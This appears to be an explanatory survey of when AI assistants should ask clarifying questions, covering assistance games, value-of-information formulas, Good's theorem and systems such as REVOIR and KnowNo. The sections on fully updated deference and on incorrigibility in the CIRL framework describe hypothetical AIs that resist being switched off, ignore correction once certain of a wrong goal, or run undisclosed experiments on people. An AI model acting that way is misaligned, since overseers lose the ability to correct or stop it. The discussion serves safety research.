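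The theorem assumes that sending messages takes no time or effort and that both sides understand them. Emmons and colleagues discuss these assumptions for a related theorem, in which an assistant that cannot tell the human which software version to install hides the ones it knows won't work. They write that real communication takes time and effort and is sometimes misunderstood, so they expect such interference to matter even for assistants that can send text. They also point out that asking would be reasonable if the assistant had one decision to make, but cumbersome if it had many. An assistant that penalises itself too heavily for interrupting might therefore run small undisclosed experiments on the person instead of asking.

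### When there is nothing left to learn

An assistant has a reason to ask only while it is unsure of the goal. This is usually fine, because once the person has explained that "old" means "finished projects", more questions about the word are just annoying. It becomes a problem when the assistant has stopped learning but is still wrong about the goal, because it no longer has a reason to ask.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call this the problem of fully updated deference. They dispute the hope that an AI unsure of its goal would let people switch it off. *Problem of fully updated deference* first gives the case for that hope. Suppose the AI thinks that one of several very different goals is right and that people know which one. It starts pursuing its best guess and sees its programmers reach for the off switch, which is evidence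 that the guess was wrong. If it lets them switch it off, they will pursue the right goal themselves, perhaps clumsily, and that may well be better than the AI acting on its next guess.

The case for asking is weak when there are only two candidate goals, such as making paperclips and making staples, because the AI can split its effort evenly and do fairly well either way. The case gets stronger as the number of candidates grows, since an AI that splits its effort among a million goals achieves almost nothing on any of them.

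But the AI could instead avoid being switched off, learn from people which goal is right, and then pursue that goal itself, more effectively than they could. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it has reason to resist the off switch now.

This would be harmless if the AI always ended up with the right goal. MIRI is concerned that nobody knows how to specify a prior that would lead there, so the AI would probably become certain of a wrong goal. Making the AI believe that it can't learn the goal by watching people wouldn't fix this, because it would then have no reason to think that people would pursue the goal well if it let them take over. Making some of its uncertainty impossible to resolve wouldn't work either, because the AI would average over what remains and act as if it had a fixed goal.

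Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the argument with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. Its makers argue that it should let them switch it off so that the colour will at least be right. The AI instead asks them for humanity's favourite colour, and when they answer red, it kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

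The AI asked a clarifying question that was sensible given its goal. It asked about colour because colour was the only thing it was unsure about. An assistant clearing out a folder has the same limitation on a smaller scale. If its prior contains only "finished projects" and "untouched for a year" as possible meanings, it may ask which the person means, but it will never ask whether some of the files are evidence in a lawsuit.

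### Mistakes that no answer corrects

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a worked example of an AI with the wrong reward function. The AI can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky option worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. Only the human knows θ. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, in which case the AI believes the risky option is worth 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

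An AI with the sign error always takes the risky option, because both 2 and 54 are more than 1. In one case in twenty, the AI has the error and θ is 1, so the human loses 50. These cases subtract 2.5 from the human's average payoff, and no other outcome is worth more than 2, so the human loses on average whatever instructions they give. An off switch doesn't help if the AI decides whether to obey it, because the AI calculates that carrying on is better.

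Telling this AI the value of θ would not change what it does either, so it has no reason to ask, even if it is completely unsure of θ. An assistant has a reason to ask only if it is uncertain and expects that some answer would change what it does.

Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same trouble. A wrong model of the person could too. If the assistant assumes that people say "keep it" out of habit, whether or not they need the file, it will ignore the one answer that should have stopped it. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) point out in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that accurate models of how people act on their goals remain an open problem after decades of research.

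An earlier proof showed that an AI does no harm on average by departing from a human's instructions, but Carey explains that the proof assumes the AI's belief about θ is correct. He also tries programming the AI to shut down whenever the human tells it to, whatever it has calculated. This works in the simplest version of the game, where the human's expected gain is then 0.9, but fails when the AI can avoid the situations in which the switch works. A rule that an assistant must always ask before deleting has a similar weakness, because an assistant that sees no use for the answer may find a way to clear the folder that doesn't count as deleting.

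### Russell's replies

Russell, who helped develop the assistance game, replied to MIRI's argument with three main points in an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published.

A separate complaint is that nobody knows how to build an assistance game into a modern AI at all. Russell answered that this is true, at most, of systems based purely on deep learning, and that other kinds of AI program exist. Yudkowsky conceded that people can train some systems to pursue simple goals in well-defined artificial environments, but said they can't train them to pursue goals in the real world. AssistanceZero later used deep learning to play an assistance game, but in the kind of environment Yudkowsky described, a world made of blocks with an exact scoring rule.

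Russell also argued that a method for learning human values is real progress over trying to write the values down. He compared it to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number. Writing an algorithm to compute the root is much easier than guessing the answer, and nobody would say that the algorithm merely moves the problem elsewhere. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning values is almost certainly simpler than the values themselves. But he said that if the rule leads the AI to the wrong values, having learned them doesn't make it any more willing to be switched off.

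Russell maintained that the AI would let people switch it off. He said the proposal is hard to understand without following the AI's reasoning over time, from a weak prior that gradually converges. A weak prior commits the AI to very little at the start, so an assistant with one should stay unsure about many things for a long time and have reason to keep asking about them.

Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their colleagues want machines that provably converge to the right purpose. *Problem of fully updated deference* accepts that a prior that reliably did so would solve most of the problem, but the two sides disagree about whether anyone can write one. Carey is pessimistic. He argues that to be safe in this way, an AI would have to be uncertain about everything that could possibly matter, and that exact reasoning over that many possibilities is far beyond any computer. Programmers would therefore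 have to use approximations that were free of serious mistakes.

MIRI's argument is about an AI powerful enough to learn nearly everything it can about people and then resist them. An assistant that clears out folders is unlikely to run out of things to learn about its user. But its prior could easily leave out the right answer, so Carey's problem seems more pressing for everyday assistants.

### Taking the person's actions as a message

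An assistant that interprets a person too literally can also get stuck, even when its prior includes the right answer and its reward function is correct. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show this with a human and a robot building one of two shapes out of blocks. Two blocks are already in place, and the human and robot will each add one more. The first shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top. The human wants the first shape, but the robot initially thinks the second is three times as likely.

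The human puts a block at the side. The robot assumes that she acts as she would if she were alone. Someone alone who wanted the first shape would always put a block there, and someone who wanted the second would do so half the time, since either block could go first. The robot therefore doubles the odds of the first shape from 1 to 3 to 2 to 3, a probability of 0.4. It still favours the second shape, so it puts its block on top and finishes the wrong one. If the human had put her block on top instead, the robot would have ruled out the first shape, so neither move gets her the shape she wants. This happens whenever the robot's prior for the first shape is below one third, and assuming that the human is more rational doesn't help.

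The remedy is for the robot to take into account that the human knows it is watching. If she had wanted the second shape, she could have put her block on top and left no doubt, so she must want the first. The robot becomes practically certain of this after one move, however unlikely it thought the first shape was to begin with. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible joint strategy, and that a computer can find it quickly, in games where every goal has an action that is best for that goal alone and doesn't make the human do any worse at the task.

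Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the method only in calculations for the block example, with no human participants. A real person who hadn't thought about how the robot would interpret her might put a block at the side while wanting the second shape, and the robot would then be confidently wrong. They reply that their robot at least responds more to what people do than a literal robot does, which gives people more control over the result. If the blocks game allowed speech, the robot could also ask which shape she wanted, and she wouldn't have to guess how it reasons. But neither method helps if she wants a third shape to which the robot assigns zero probability, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

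## When a question is worth asking

In an assistance game, the assistant asks a question whenever asking has the highest expected reward. To judge this, it has to estimate how much better it would do with the answer than without it. Decision theorists call this gain the value of information. The usual sources for the idea are Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and Ronald Howard's paper "Information Value Theory" (1966).

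### The formula

Let b(θ) be the probability the assistant gives to intent θ, and let U(a, θ) be the score for taking action a when the person wants θ. If the assistant acts now, the best it can expect is

V(b) = max over a of Σ_θ b(θ) U(a, θ)

That is, it averages each action's score over the possible intents and takes the action with the highest average. If it asks question q and hears answer y, its belief changes to b_y, and the best it can then expect is V(b_y). It doesn't know beforehand which answer it will get, so it averages over the answers:

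VoI(q) = Σ_y P(y | q) V(b_y) − V(b)

The assistant should ask question q when VoI(q) exceeds the asking cost c, measured in the same units as the scores. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use this rule for language model agents in *Value of Information*. If several questions pass the test, their agent asks the one with the largest VoI(q) − c, then repeats the calculation with its updated belief.

A question has no value under the formula if the assistant would archive the same files whatever the answer, even if the assistant would learn a lot about the person.

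Raiffa and Schlaifer measured the value of information as a rise in expected utility, as the formula does, while Howard measured it as the most a decision-maker should pay for the answer. The two measures can rank pieces of information differently when the decision-maker dislikes risk. In an example from *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, one department chooses between nothing and an even bet on winning or losing $1,000. Another chooses between a sure $1,000 and a bet with a 90% chance of winning $2,000 and a 10% chance of losing $2,000. At some levels of risk aversion, learning the result of the $1,000 bet raises expected utility more, yet learning the result of the $2,000 bet is worth more money. An assistant that runs several jobs for one person would face this kind of comparison if it tried to interrupt only once. In the examples below, scores and penalties are points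 that add and subtract, so the two measures agree.

### Why a free answer cannot hurt on average

The statistician I. J. Good proved in a three-page note of 1967 that free information never has negative expected value for a single rational agent. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, goes through the proof, which is short. For each action a and answer y, let

f(a, y) = Σ_θ b(θ) P(y | θ) U(a, θ)

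Let f(a, y) be the part of action a's expected score that comes from cases where the person would answer y. Without asking, the assistant must choose one action for every case, so its best expected score is max over a of Σ_y f(a, y). If it asks, it can choose a different action for each answer, so its best expected score is Σ_y max over a of f(a, y). Asking can't lower this score, because after any answer the assistant can still do what it would have done without asking. Asking raises the score unless a single action is best whatever the answer.

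The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The answer costs nothing, in time or anything else.
- The assistant updates its belief by Bayes' rule and then takes the action with the highest expected score.
- Asking doesn't change which actions are available, how they score, or what the person wants.
- The expectation uses the assistant's own probabilities, which may be wrong.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion clearly false and examines what the proof presupposes. Cases outside its assumptions are easy to find. If an assistant asks in an office-wide channel whether to delete the draft redundancy letters, the question does harm by revealing the letters before anyone answers. One could count that harm against asking, but then the question wouldn't meet the theorem's assumption that information is free.

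Others found versions of the result before Good. Torsell traces them to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Leonard Savage's 1954 book on statistics. Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer about why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. He added that consulting one's existing records is also an observation, so the theorem covers it too. It also covers an assistant taking a second to check which programs use a spreadsheet.

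### The shared folder in numbers

Suppose the assistant assigns a probability of 0.8 to the person meaning "finished projects" and 0.2 to "untouched for a year". It can sort by project, sort by date, or do nothing. Doing nothing scores 0. Archiving the right files scores 10, and archiving the wrong ones scores 6 because the person can fetch them back. Permanently deleting the right files also scores 10, but deleting the wrong ones scores −40.

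| | Archive | Delete permanently |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score of acting now | 9.2 | 0 |
| Expected score after a perfect answer | 10 | 10 |
| Value of a perfect answer | 0.8 | 10 |
| Value of an answer that is correct 90% of the time | 0.4 | 6.4 |
| Uncertainty before asking | 0.72 bits | 0.72 bits |

If the assistant archives by project, its expected payoff is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2. If it deletes by project, its expected payoff is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0, no better than leaving the folder alone. A perfect answer to a clarifying question guarantees 10 in both cases. If asking reduces that payoff by 2, leaving 8, the assistant should ask before deleting but not before archiving.

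People also answer carelessly or misread the question. Suppose the answer is correct 90% of the time under either reading. There is then a 0.72 probability that the person means "finished projects" and says so, and a 0.02 probability that they mean "untouched for a year" but say "finished projects". Deleting by project after that answer contributes 0.72 × 10 − 0.02 × 40 = 6.4 points. If the person says "untouched for a year", the assistant is only 69% sure that they mean it, and deleting by date would lose points on average, so the assistant does nothing. The answer is worth 6.4 points, still well above the points lost by asking. But in one case in fifty the answer leads the assistant to delete the wrong files when it could have left the folder alone, which is consistent with Good's theorem because the theorem concerns the average.

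### Reducing uncertainty is a different goal

Many systems ask questions until they are confident enough, or choose the question they expect to reduce their uncertainty most. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit, and the assistant's 80/20 belief has −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or 0.72 bits. A perfect answer removes all 0.72 bits whether the assistant is archiving or deleting, so the two questions have the same expected information gain.

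No single confidence threshold works for both deleting files and archiving them. An assistant that acts once it is 75% sure will delete files without asking, and one that waits until it is 90% sure will ask needless questions before archiving. If asking carries a penalty of 2 and always gets a perfect answer, the right threshold for deleting is 96%. For archiving, asking is never better than acting, even if the two readings are equally likely.

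Dong and colleagues tested a value-of-information agent on four kinds of task: guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, recommending a flight and shopping online. A correct diagnosis counted ten times as much as a correct animal guess. The agent matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It needed no tuning, while the alternatives included confidence thresholds that the researchers had tuned to the task and the penalty for asking.

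*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current models can tell useful facts from useless ones without such a calculation. In its 43 planning tasks, an operator knows facts missing from the assistant's records. A solver works out which facts change the best plan, and the researchers added similar-sounding facts that don't. For example, one van's 10:00 return deadline may affect the best plan, while another's 10:40 deadline does not. Four frontier models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that didn't. The difference is small, given that the models knew they would be scored on their first plan.

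People may do something closer to the calculation. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) models people as more likely to ask a clarifying question when their expected regret is higher. Expected regret is how much worse their best available action is, on average, than what they would do if they knew everything. This equals the value of a perfect answer, which is 0.8 when archiving and 10 when deleting.

### When to do nothing, ask or act

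An assistant that notices a possible task also has to decide whether the person wants help at all. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Eric Horvitz, 1999) gives a rule for this decision. Horvitz's program LookOut read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

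Each option gets one utility if the user wants the service and another if they don't. Suppose these are the utilities:

| | User wants to schedule | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Open the calendar | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

The expected utility of opening the calendar is p, that of asking is 0.8 + 0.1p, and that of doing nothing is 1 − 0.6p. To maximize expected utility, LookOut should do nothing when p is below 0.29, ask when p is between 0.29 and 0.89, and open the calendar when p is above 0.89. If it couldn't ask, it should open the calendar when p is above 0.625 and do nothing when p is below that.

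The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted calendar window is worse for someone deep in other work, so the program should be surer before opening one. Someone in a rush loses more if help doesn't come, which lowers the threshold for acting. If interruptions became disruptive enough to lower both utilities for asking by 0.3, asking would not be the best choice at any value of p.

Horvitz directly assigned utilities to asking instead of deriving them from the possible answers, which is reasonable when the only question is "Shall I?" He also let users set the utilities or the thresholds themselves. LookOut delayed its offer according to the length of the email, because people wanted time to read first. If the user didn't reply to its question, it apologised and disappeared, waiting longer when it estimated that the user probably wanted help. If it couldn't work out the day of a meeting,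 it showed the whole week. Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly. An assistant could also do this by archiving files when its confidence is too low to delete them.

### How REVOIR makes the calculation

LookOut considered one goal, and its classifier learned from about 1,000 emails. An assistant that takes instructions in ordinary language starts with neither a list of possible intents nor the scores. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to supply all of these. Its system, REVOIR, treats the conversation as an assistance game with a fixed model of the person. Tan Zhi-Xuan, one of REVOIR's designers, led the earlier work on CLIPS, which could not ask questions.

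Suppose someone asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a story with several film and television versions. REVOIR goes through these steps:

1. It lists up to five readings, such as the 1947 film and the 1994 remake.
2. It rates each reading from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and scales the ratings into weights that sum to 1.
3. It drafts an answer and rates how well that answer would serve a person with each reading in mind. The weighted average, minus the cost of reading the answer, is the value of acting.
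4. It drafts five questions. For each question and each reading, it writes the reply that such a person would give, updates its weights, drafts a new answer and rates that. The average, minus the cost of reading the question and writing the reply, is the value of asking.
5. It asks the best question if that is worth more than acting. After a real reply, it starts again.

The person sets a word budget for each message, for instance 100 words to read and 50 to write. Words within the budget carry no penalty. Beyond it, the penalty rises, reaching 1, the highest possible score for an answer, when a message is twice its budget. A short question with a short reply therefore carries no penalty, although it still interrupts the person. A later section covers the burden that questions place on people.

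The value of acting changes if the person can correct a wrong answer, because a correction also tells the assistant what they meant. REVOIR adds to this value the chance of a correction multiplied by what the assistant would gain from trying again. It estimates that chance as 1 minus the weight of the most likely reading. For the shared folder, the chance would be 0.2.

Suppose an assistant has an 80% chance of choosing the right files to delete, and deleted files stay in a bin until midnight. Deleting the right files scores 10, and asking first subtracts 2. If the assistant deletes the wrong files and the person notices in time, it restores them and deletes the right ones, which scores 8 because of the inconvenience. If the person always notices, deleting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6 on average, while asking first is worth 10 − 2 = 8, so the assistant should delete the files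 and wait for an objection. If the person notices only a fraction r of mistakes, and a missed mistake scores −40, deleting at once is worth 9.6r. It is then better than asking only if the person catches more than about 83% of mistakes before midnight.

### Ambiguous questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous factual questions. A language model played the person, and the same model scored the answers from 0 to 1. The researchers compared REVOIR with several other methods:

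- **ReAct** prompts a model to reason briefly and then either ask or answer. A variant takes a majority vote over 20 such attempts and picks the best.
- **Entropy thresholding** asks until the belief is concentrated enough.
- **REIGN** is REVOIR with information gain in place of the quality of the answer.
- **ReflectionDPO** fine-tunes a model to ask questions.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. The small budget allows 100 words to read and 50 to write, and the large one allows 400 and 200.

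| Method | Questions, no corrections allowed | Score | Questions plus corrections, when allowed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| ReAct, vote over 20 | 5.6 | 0.564 | 7.2 | 0.552 |
| Entropy thresholding | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| ReflectionDPO | 3.3 | 0.451 | 5.0 | 0.493 |
| REIGN, small budget | 2.0 | 0.526 | 3.6 | 0.560 |
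| REIGN, large budget | 9.1 | 0.536 | 10.2 | 0.556 |
| REVOIR, small budget | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, large budget | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.9 | 0.562 |

A model that saw the correct answer and only had to rephrase it scored 0.619, so there was little room for improvement. On this model, REVOIR's main advantage is that it asks fewer questions. With the small budget, it came within 0.004 of ReAct while asking half as many. Voting over 20 attempts gave the best score without corrections, but used over three times as much text as the REVOIR setting that used the most. REIGN with the large budget asked nine questions and did no better than REVOIR with two, because many of its questions reduced its uncertainty without improving the answer.

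When the simulated person could correct mistakes, REVOIR asked roughly half as many questions at every budget, and the total of questions and corrections fell at six of the seven budgets. ReAct asked more questions than it had without corrections, although its instructions allowed it to answer sooner and rely on them.

On two larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR gave more correct answers than every version of ReAct, and the ReAct versions asked very few questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also ran ReAct on GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, and above the low setting it asked very few questions. Its answers improved only slightly, and not steadily, as effort rose. The researchers think the model used the extra reasoning to polish its answer instead of checking whether it had understood the question. They found similar trends in two other small models, Gemini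 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5.

A result from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also complicates the case for asking questions. With some reasoning switched on, the model scored higher by answering at once than with any method that asked questions. To the question about Santa, it listed the actors from four versions. This worked well because the scoring didn't penalise length, and a person might not mind the longer answer either. Covering every interpretation wouldn't help with the shared folder, because the assistant can't carry out every possible meaning of an instruction to delete files.

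### Cooking breakfast

ADAPT, the other test, has a simulated household robot cook meals for people with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the percentage of preferences the robot satisfies. The table shows results for people whose preferences the system had not seen, and all results use Llama-3.1-70B.

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
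| Never ask | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| ReflectionDPO | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always ask | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR with examples of other people's preferences | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Told the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR nearly matched the robot that always asks, with a tenth of the questions, and beat it when given examples. The version that achieved this keeps a separate probability for each preference. Another version used the same rule for when to ask but weighed whole sets of preferences. Without examples, it satisfied only 33–36% of preferences, no better than ReAct. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from how the system represents its beliefs about preferences.

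To simplify the calculation, REVOIR also had to ask everything before it started cooking, so it couldn't ask about anything it discovered halfway through.

### Looking only one question ahead

REVOIR and the agent built by Dong and colleagues both calculate a question's value as if they will act straight after the next answer. This can make useful questions look worthless. Suppose an assistant may delete a project's files only if the client and the accountant have both finished with them, and each has a 50% chance of having finished. Deleting scores 10 if both have finished and −40 otherwise. If the client says yes, there is still a 50% chance that the accountant needs the files, so the assistant would still do nothing, and the calculated value of asking the client is 0. The same is true of asking the accountant, so the assistant never asks either of them.

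A better plan is to ask the client first, and ask the accountant only if the client says yes. The assistant then gets to delete the files a quarter of the time, which earns 2.5 points on average. If each question deducts 1 point, the average deduction is 1.5 points, because half the time the client says no and the assistant doesn't need to ask the accountant. The average net gain is 1 point.

Tang and colleagues found this pattern in their planning tasks. In one, a 25-minute limit on passengers' rides changed the best plan only once the planner knew the other hidden facts. By contrast, a van's early return time mattered a lot by itself but hardly at all once the planner knew the rest. Planning several questions ahead would handle both cases, but the number of possible conversations grows very quickly, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work.

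### Simulated people

REVOIR predicts how the person will reply by having a language model play them, and in the tests another language model plays the person. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had nine people at their university read some of the conversations. The readers' judgments of whether an answer was satisfactory matched the simulated person's in 72 of 89 cases. But the readers rejected only 15 answers, and the simulated person had accepted 7 of those. The researchers also made the simulated person give replies like "Just go with your best guess" a fifth of the time. REVOIR still performed well, even though its predictions didn't include such replies.

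Real people can be less forthcoming. Tang and colleagues had 19 participants play the operator in 79 sessions. After the assistant submitted a wrong plan, 43% of the participants' replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with only 7% of an ordinary simulated operator's replies. An assistant that expects people to behave like the simulated operator will overvalue corrections and act when it should ask. In the folder example, acting first requires the person to catch 83% of mistakes, and people who behaved like these participants would catch far fewer.

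### Estimates that come from the assistant

The rule can give the wrong answer if its inputs are wrong. Suppose the assistant is 97% sure that "old" means "finished projects" when the evidence supports only 80%. It calculates that deleting is worth 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 40 = 8.5, compared with 8 for asking, so it deletes without asking. At 80%, the expected score for deleting is actually 0. A mistake about the stakes can have the same effect. If the assistant wrongly believes that the folder has a backup, it will use the scores for archiving and not ask.

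REVOIR weights each reading by how well it fits the conversation, which is not quite its probability either. A far-fetched reading that contradicts nothing can therefore get as much weight as an obvious one. The same language model generates the readings, weights them, simulates the replies and rates the results. If the first step misses a reading, the later steps are unlikely to reveal the omission.

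Good's theorem needs adjusting for language models because it assumes the assistant has the same actions to choose from before and after the answer. A language model writes new options each time, and they may be worse. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that asking is still worthwhile if the value of the answer exceeds ε + (D − ε)δ^K. Here D is the range of possible scores, K is the number of options the model drafts, and each draft has a probability of at least 1 − δ of coming within ε of the best. When the assistant is deleting files, D is 50. If each draft has a 70% chance of coming within 1 point of the best, the bound with one draft is 15.7, which exceeds the 10 points a perfect answer is worth. With five drafts, the bound falls to about 1.1.

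An assistant can avoid relying on doubtful probabilities by ignoring them. Tang and colleagues measure the value of a fact by minimax regret, the most that the safest plan could lose because the fact is unknown. In the folder example, this value is 10 points for deleting, where the safest plan is to do nothing, and 4 for archiving. If asking a question loses 2 points, an assistant using this measure would ask before deleting, however sure it was. It would also ask before archiving, losing 2 points to get an answer that gains 0.8 on average.

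## Finding the ambiguity and choosing the question

An assistant told to "clear out the old files" must first notice that "old" could mean two things, and then find a question whose answer would change which files it deletes. It can calculate how useful that question would be only after these two steps.

### Sampling the answers a person might give

A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so one way to look for ambiguity is to run it several times and compare the answers. Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, point out that disagreement can have two causes. A model might give several figures for Whitney Houston's Grammy awards because the person could mean awards or nominations, or because the model lacks the correct figures. A clarifying question can help only in the first case.

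Their method, Intent-Sim, therefore compares the things the person might say and ignores the model's final answers:

1. The model writes one clarifying question.
2. It then plays the person and answers that question ten times.
3. A smaller language model groups the answers that mean the same thing.
4. The method calculates the entropy of the groups. The higher the entropy, the stronger the case for asking.

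In one example, the model has to translate "There, on the trunk" and asks what type of trunk the person means. Three of the five sampled answers describe the back of a car and two describe a storage chest, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. For the Grammy question, four of the five answers specify awards won, which gives 0.72 bits. If nearly every answer agreed, the entropy would be close to zero and the assistant could go ahead without asking. That is the right result for a sentence like "She's from Boston", because people who say it almost never mean Boston, Georgia.

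Zhang and Choi tested Intent-Sim on GPT-3 and two sizes of Llama 2, so the scores are now mostly of historical interest. They measured how often each method ranked a case where clarification would help above one where it wouldn't, with random guessing scoring 0.5. Intent-Sim scored between 0.50 and 0.63 and was the best of four methods in four of the six tests. In its best test, asking about 30% of the inputs gave 49% of the improvement from asking about all of them. A simpler method that compared the model's final answers did equally well in that test.

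### Calibrating a list of actions

A robot can instead look for ambiguity in its choice of next step. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) describes KnowNo, a system in which a language model proposes several next steps for a robot. KnowNo narrows these to a shortlist. If only one step remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks for help.

The model's probabilities are unreliable by themselves, since a model that is 90% confident may be right only 70% of the time. KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets the cut-off from past cases. Suppose a designer wants the shortlist to include the right action 90% of the time, and has 99 past instructions whose right action is known. The designer looks up the probability the model gave to each right action and uses the tenth-lowest as the cut-off. If that is 0.15, an assistant that gives "finished projects" 0.8 and "untouched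 for a year" 0.2 will keep both and ask. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, it will keep only "finished projects" and act.

The 90% guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong, as long as new instructions come from the same mix as the old ones. A worse model produces longer shortlists and asks more often. But the 90% is an average over all instructions, so a system could meet it while doing much worse on the rare ones that involve deleting something. Like the confidence thresholds discussed earlier, the cut-off doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do.

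### Readings that never come up

Neither method can detect a reading that the model doesn't produce. If the model interprets "old" as the last-modified date in all ten sampled answers, the entropy is zero. In the trunk example, none of the five answers mentions a tree or an elephant.

Sometimes sampling misses a reading by chance. Ten independent samples will miss a reading with a 20% chance of appearing per sample about 11% of the time, and one with a 5% chance about 60% of the time. Zhang and Choi also used a sampling setting that favours likely answers, which makes rare readings even less likely to appear. A shortlist of actions has the same problem, because a cut-off can only keep or drop actions that are already on the list. Adding "none of these" to the list helps only if the model can detect that something is missing.

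Asking the model for variety helps a little. In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) had a model list animals that fitted some clues. Telling it to make the list diverse and representative raised a measure of diversity from 0.46 to 0.57 for lists of ten animals, but only from 0.58 to 0.60 for lists of thirty. Neither longer lists nor better prompts will produce a reading to which the model gives no probability. Some readings may also be impossible to put into words, a problem discussed in a later section.

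### Splitting the possibilities evenly

Once the assistant has some readings, it can rank its questions by expected information gain, the expected drop in uncertainty about the intent. In the earlier notation, with H for entropy, this is

EIG(q) = H(b) − Σ_y P(y | q) H(b_y)

If every reading is equally likely and leads to one definite answer, the best yes-or-no question is the one that splits the readings in half. Suppose an assistant playing Twenty Questions has twenty animals left, ten of them mammals. "Is it a mammal?" yields 1 bit of information, while "Is it a zebra?" yields only 0.29 bits on average, because the answer is nearly always no.

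Kobalczyk and colleagues built a player for an animal-guessing game. On each turn, it uses a language model to list twenty animals that fit the answers so far and draft five questions. It then answers every question for every animal and asks the one that splits the list most evenly. Because the model sometimes lists animals that contradict earlier answers, the player also checks the list and replaces them. In tests with 15 target animals and ten questions per game, this player did better than one that simply asked the model for a good question, and better than one that had the model draft five questions and pick the best.

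The player gave every animal equal weight. A version that used the model's own probabilities did much worse, apparently because the model assigns higher probabilities to certain animals whether or not they are the answer.

The same method works for writing programs, where the assistant can check the answers by running code. Suppose a person asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list. Some of the model's drafts will keep the original order and others will sort the result. The assistant can ask what the function should return for 3, 1, 3, since some drafts return 3, 1 and others return 1, 3. On two sets of programming problems, choosing four test cases this way led to more correct programs than letting the model choose them directly. Asking for the expected output could reveal more than asking the person to approve a proposed one, but it also gave the person more to work out.

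In both experiments, the method helped stronger models less. Kobalczyk and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4o-mini. Both are now old, so current models may gain even less from the explicit calculation.

### When the best split changes nothing

Splitting the list evenly suits Twenty Questions because the aim is to identify the animal. An assistant clearing out a folder only needs to know which files to delete. Suppose it considers four readings of "old files" equally likely:

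| Reading | Files to delete |
|---|---|
| Nobody has edited them for a year | 40 files |
| Nobody has edited them for two years | The same 40 |
| Their project is finished and paid for | The same 40 |
| Their project is finished, paid for or not | The same 40, plus 12 from an unpaid project |

Deleting the right files scores 10. Deleting the twelve extra files by mistake scores −40, and leaving them when they should go scores 2. If the assistant acts now, it should delete the forty, for an average of 8. It could also ask one of these questions first:

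| Question | Expected information gain | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you mean by date or by project?" | 1 bit | 0 |
| "Should files from unpaid projects go too?" | 0.81 bits | 2 |
| "Which of these four do you mean?" | 2 bits | 2 |

Asking about date or project splits the readings evenly, but the assistant would delete the same forty files after either answer. If the person says "by project", there is an even chance that the twelve should go. Deleting them would score −15 on average, and leaving them would score 6. Asking about unpaid projects gives less information but settles the only decision still open. Offering all four readings also settles it, but the person has to read and compare them.

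Tang and colleagues mention a similar finding from a version of Battleship, where asking questions that revealed a lot about the hidden board did not by itself improve play.

Information gain can still be useful for training. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of agents handling shop orders and airline bookings. They rewarded the model by how much each question and answer raised the probability it assigned to a written statement of the person's true goal. Asking nothing earned zero, so a pointless question that lowered this probability scored worse than no question. The simulated person in training revealed details only in response to specific questions, because otherwise the model could have earned the reward by asking anything.

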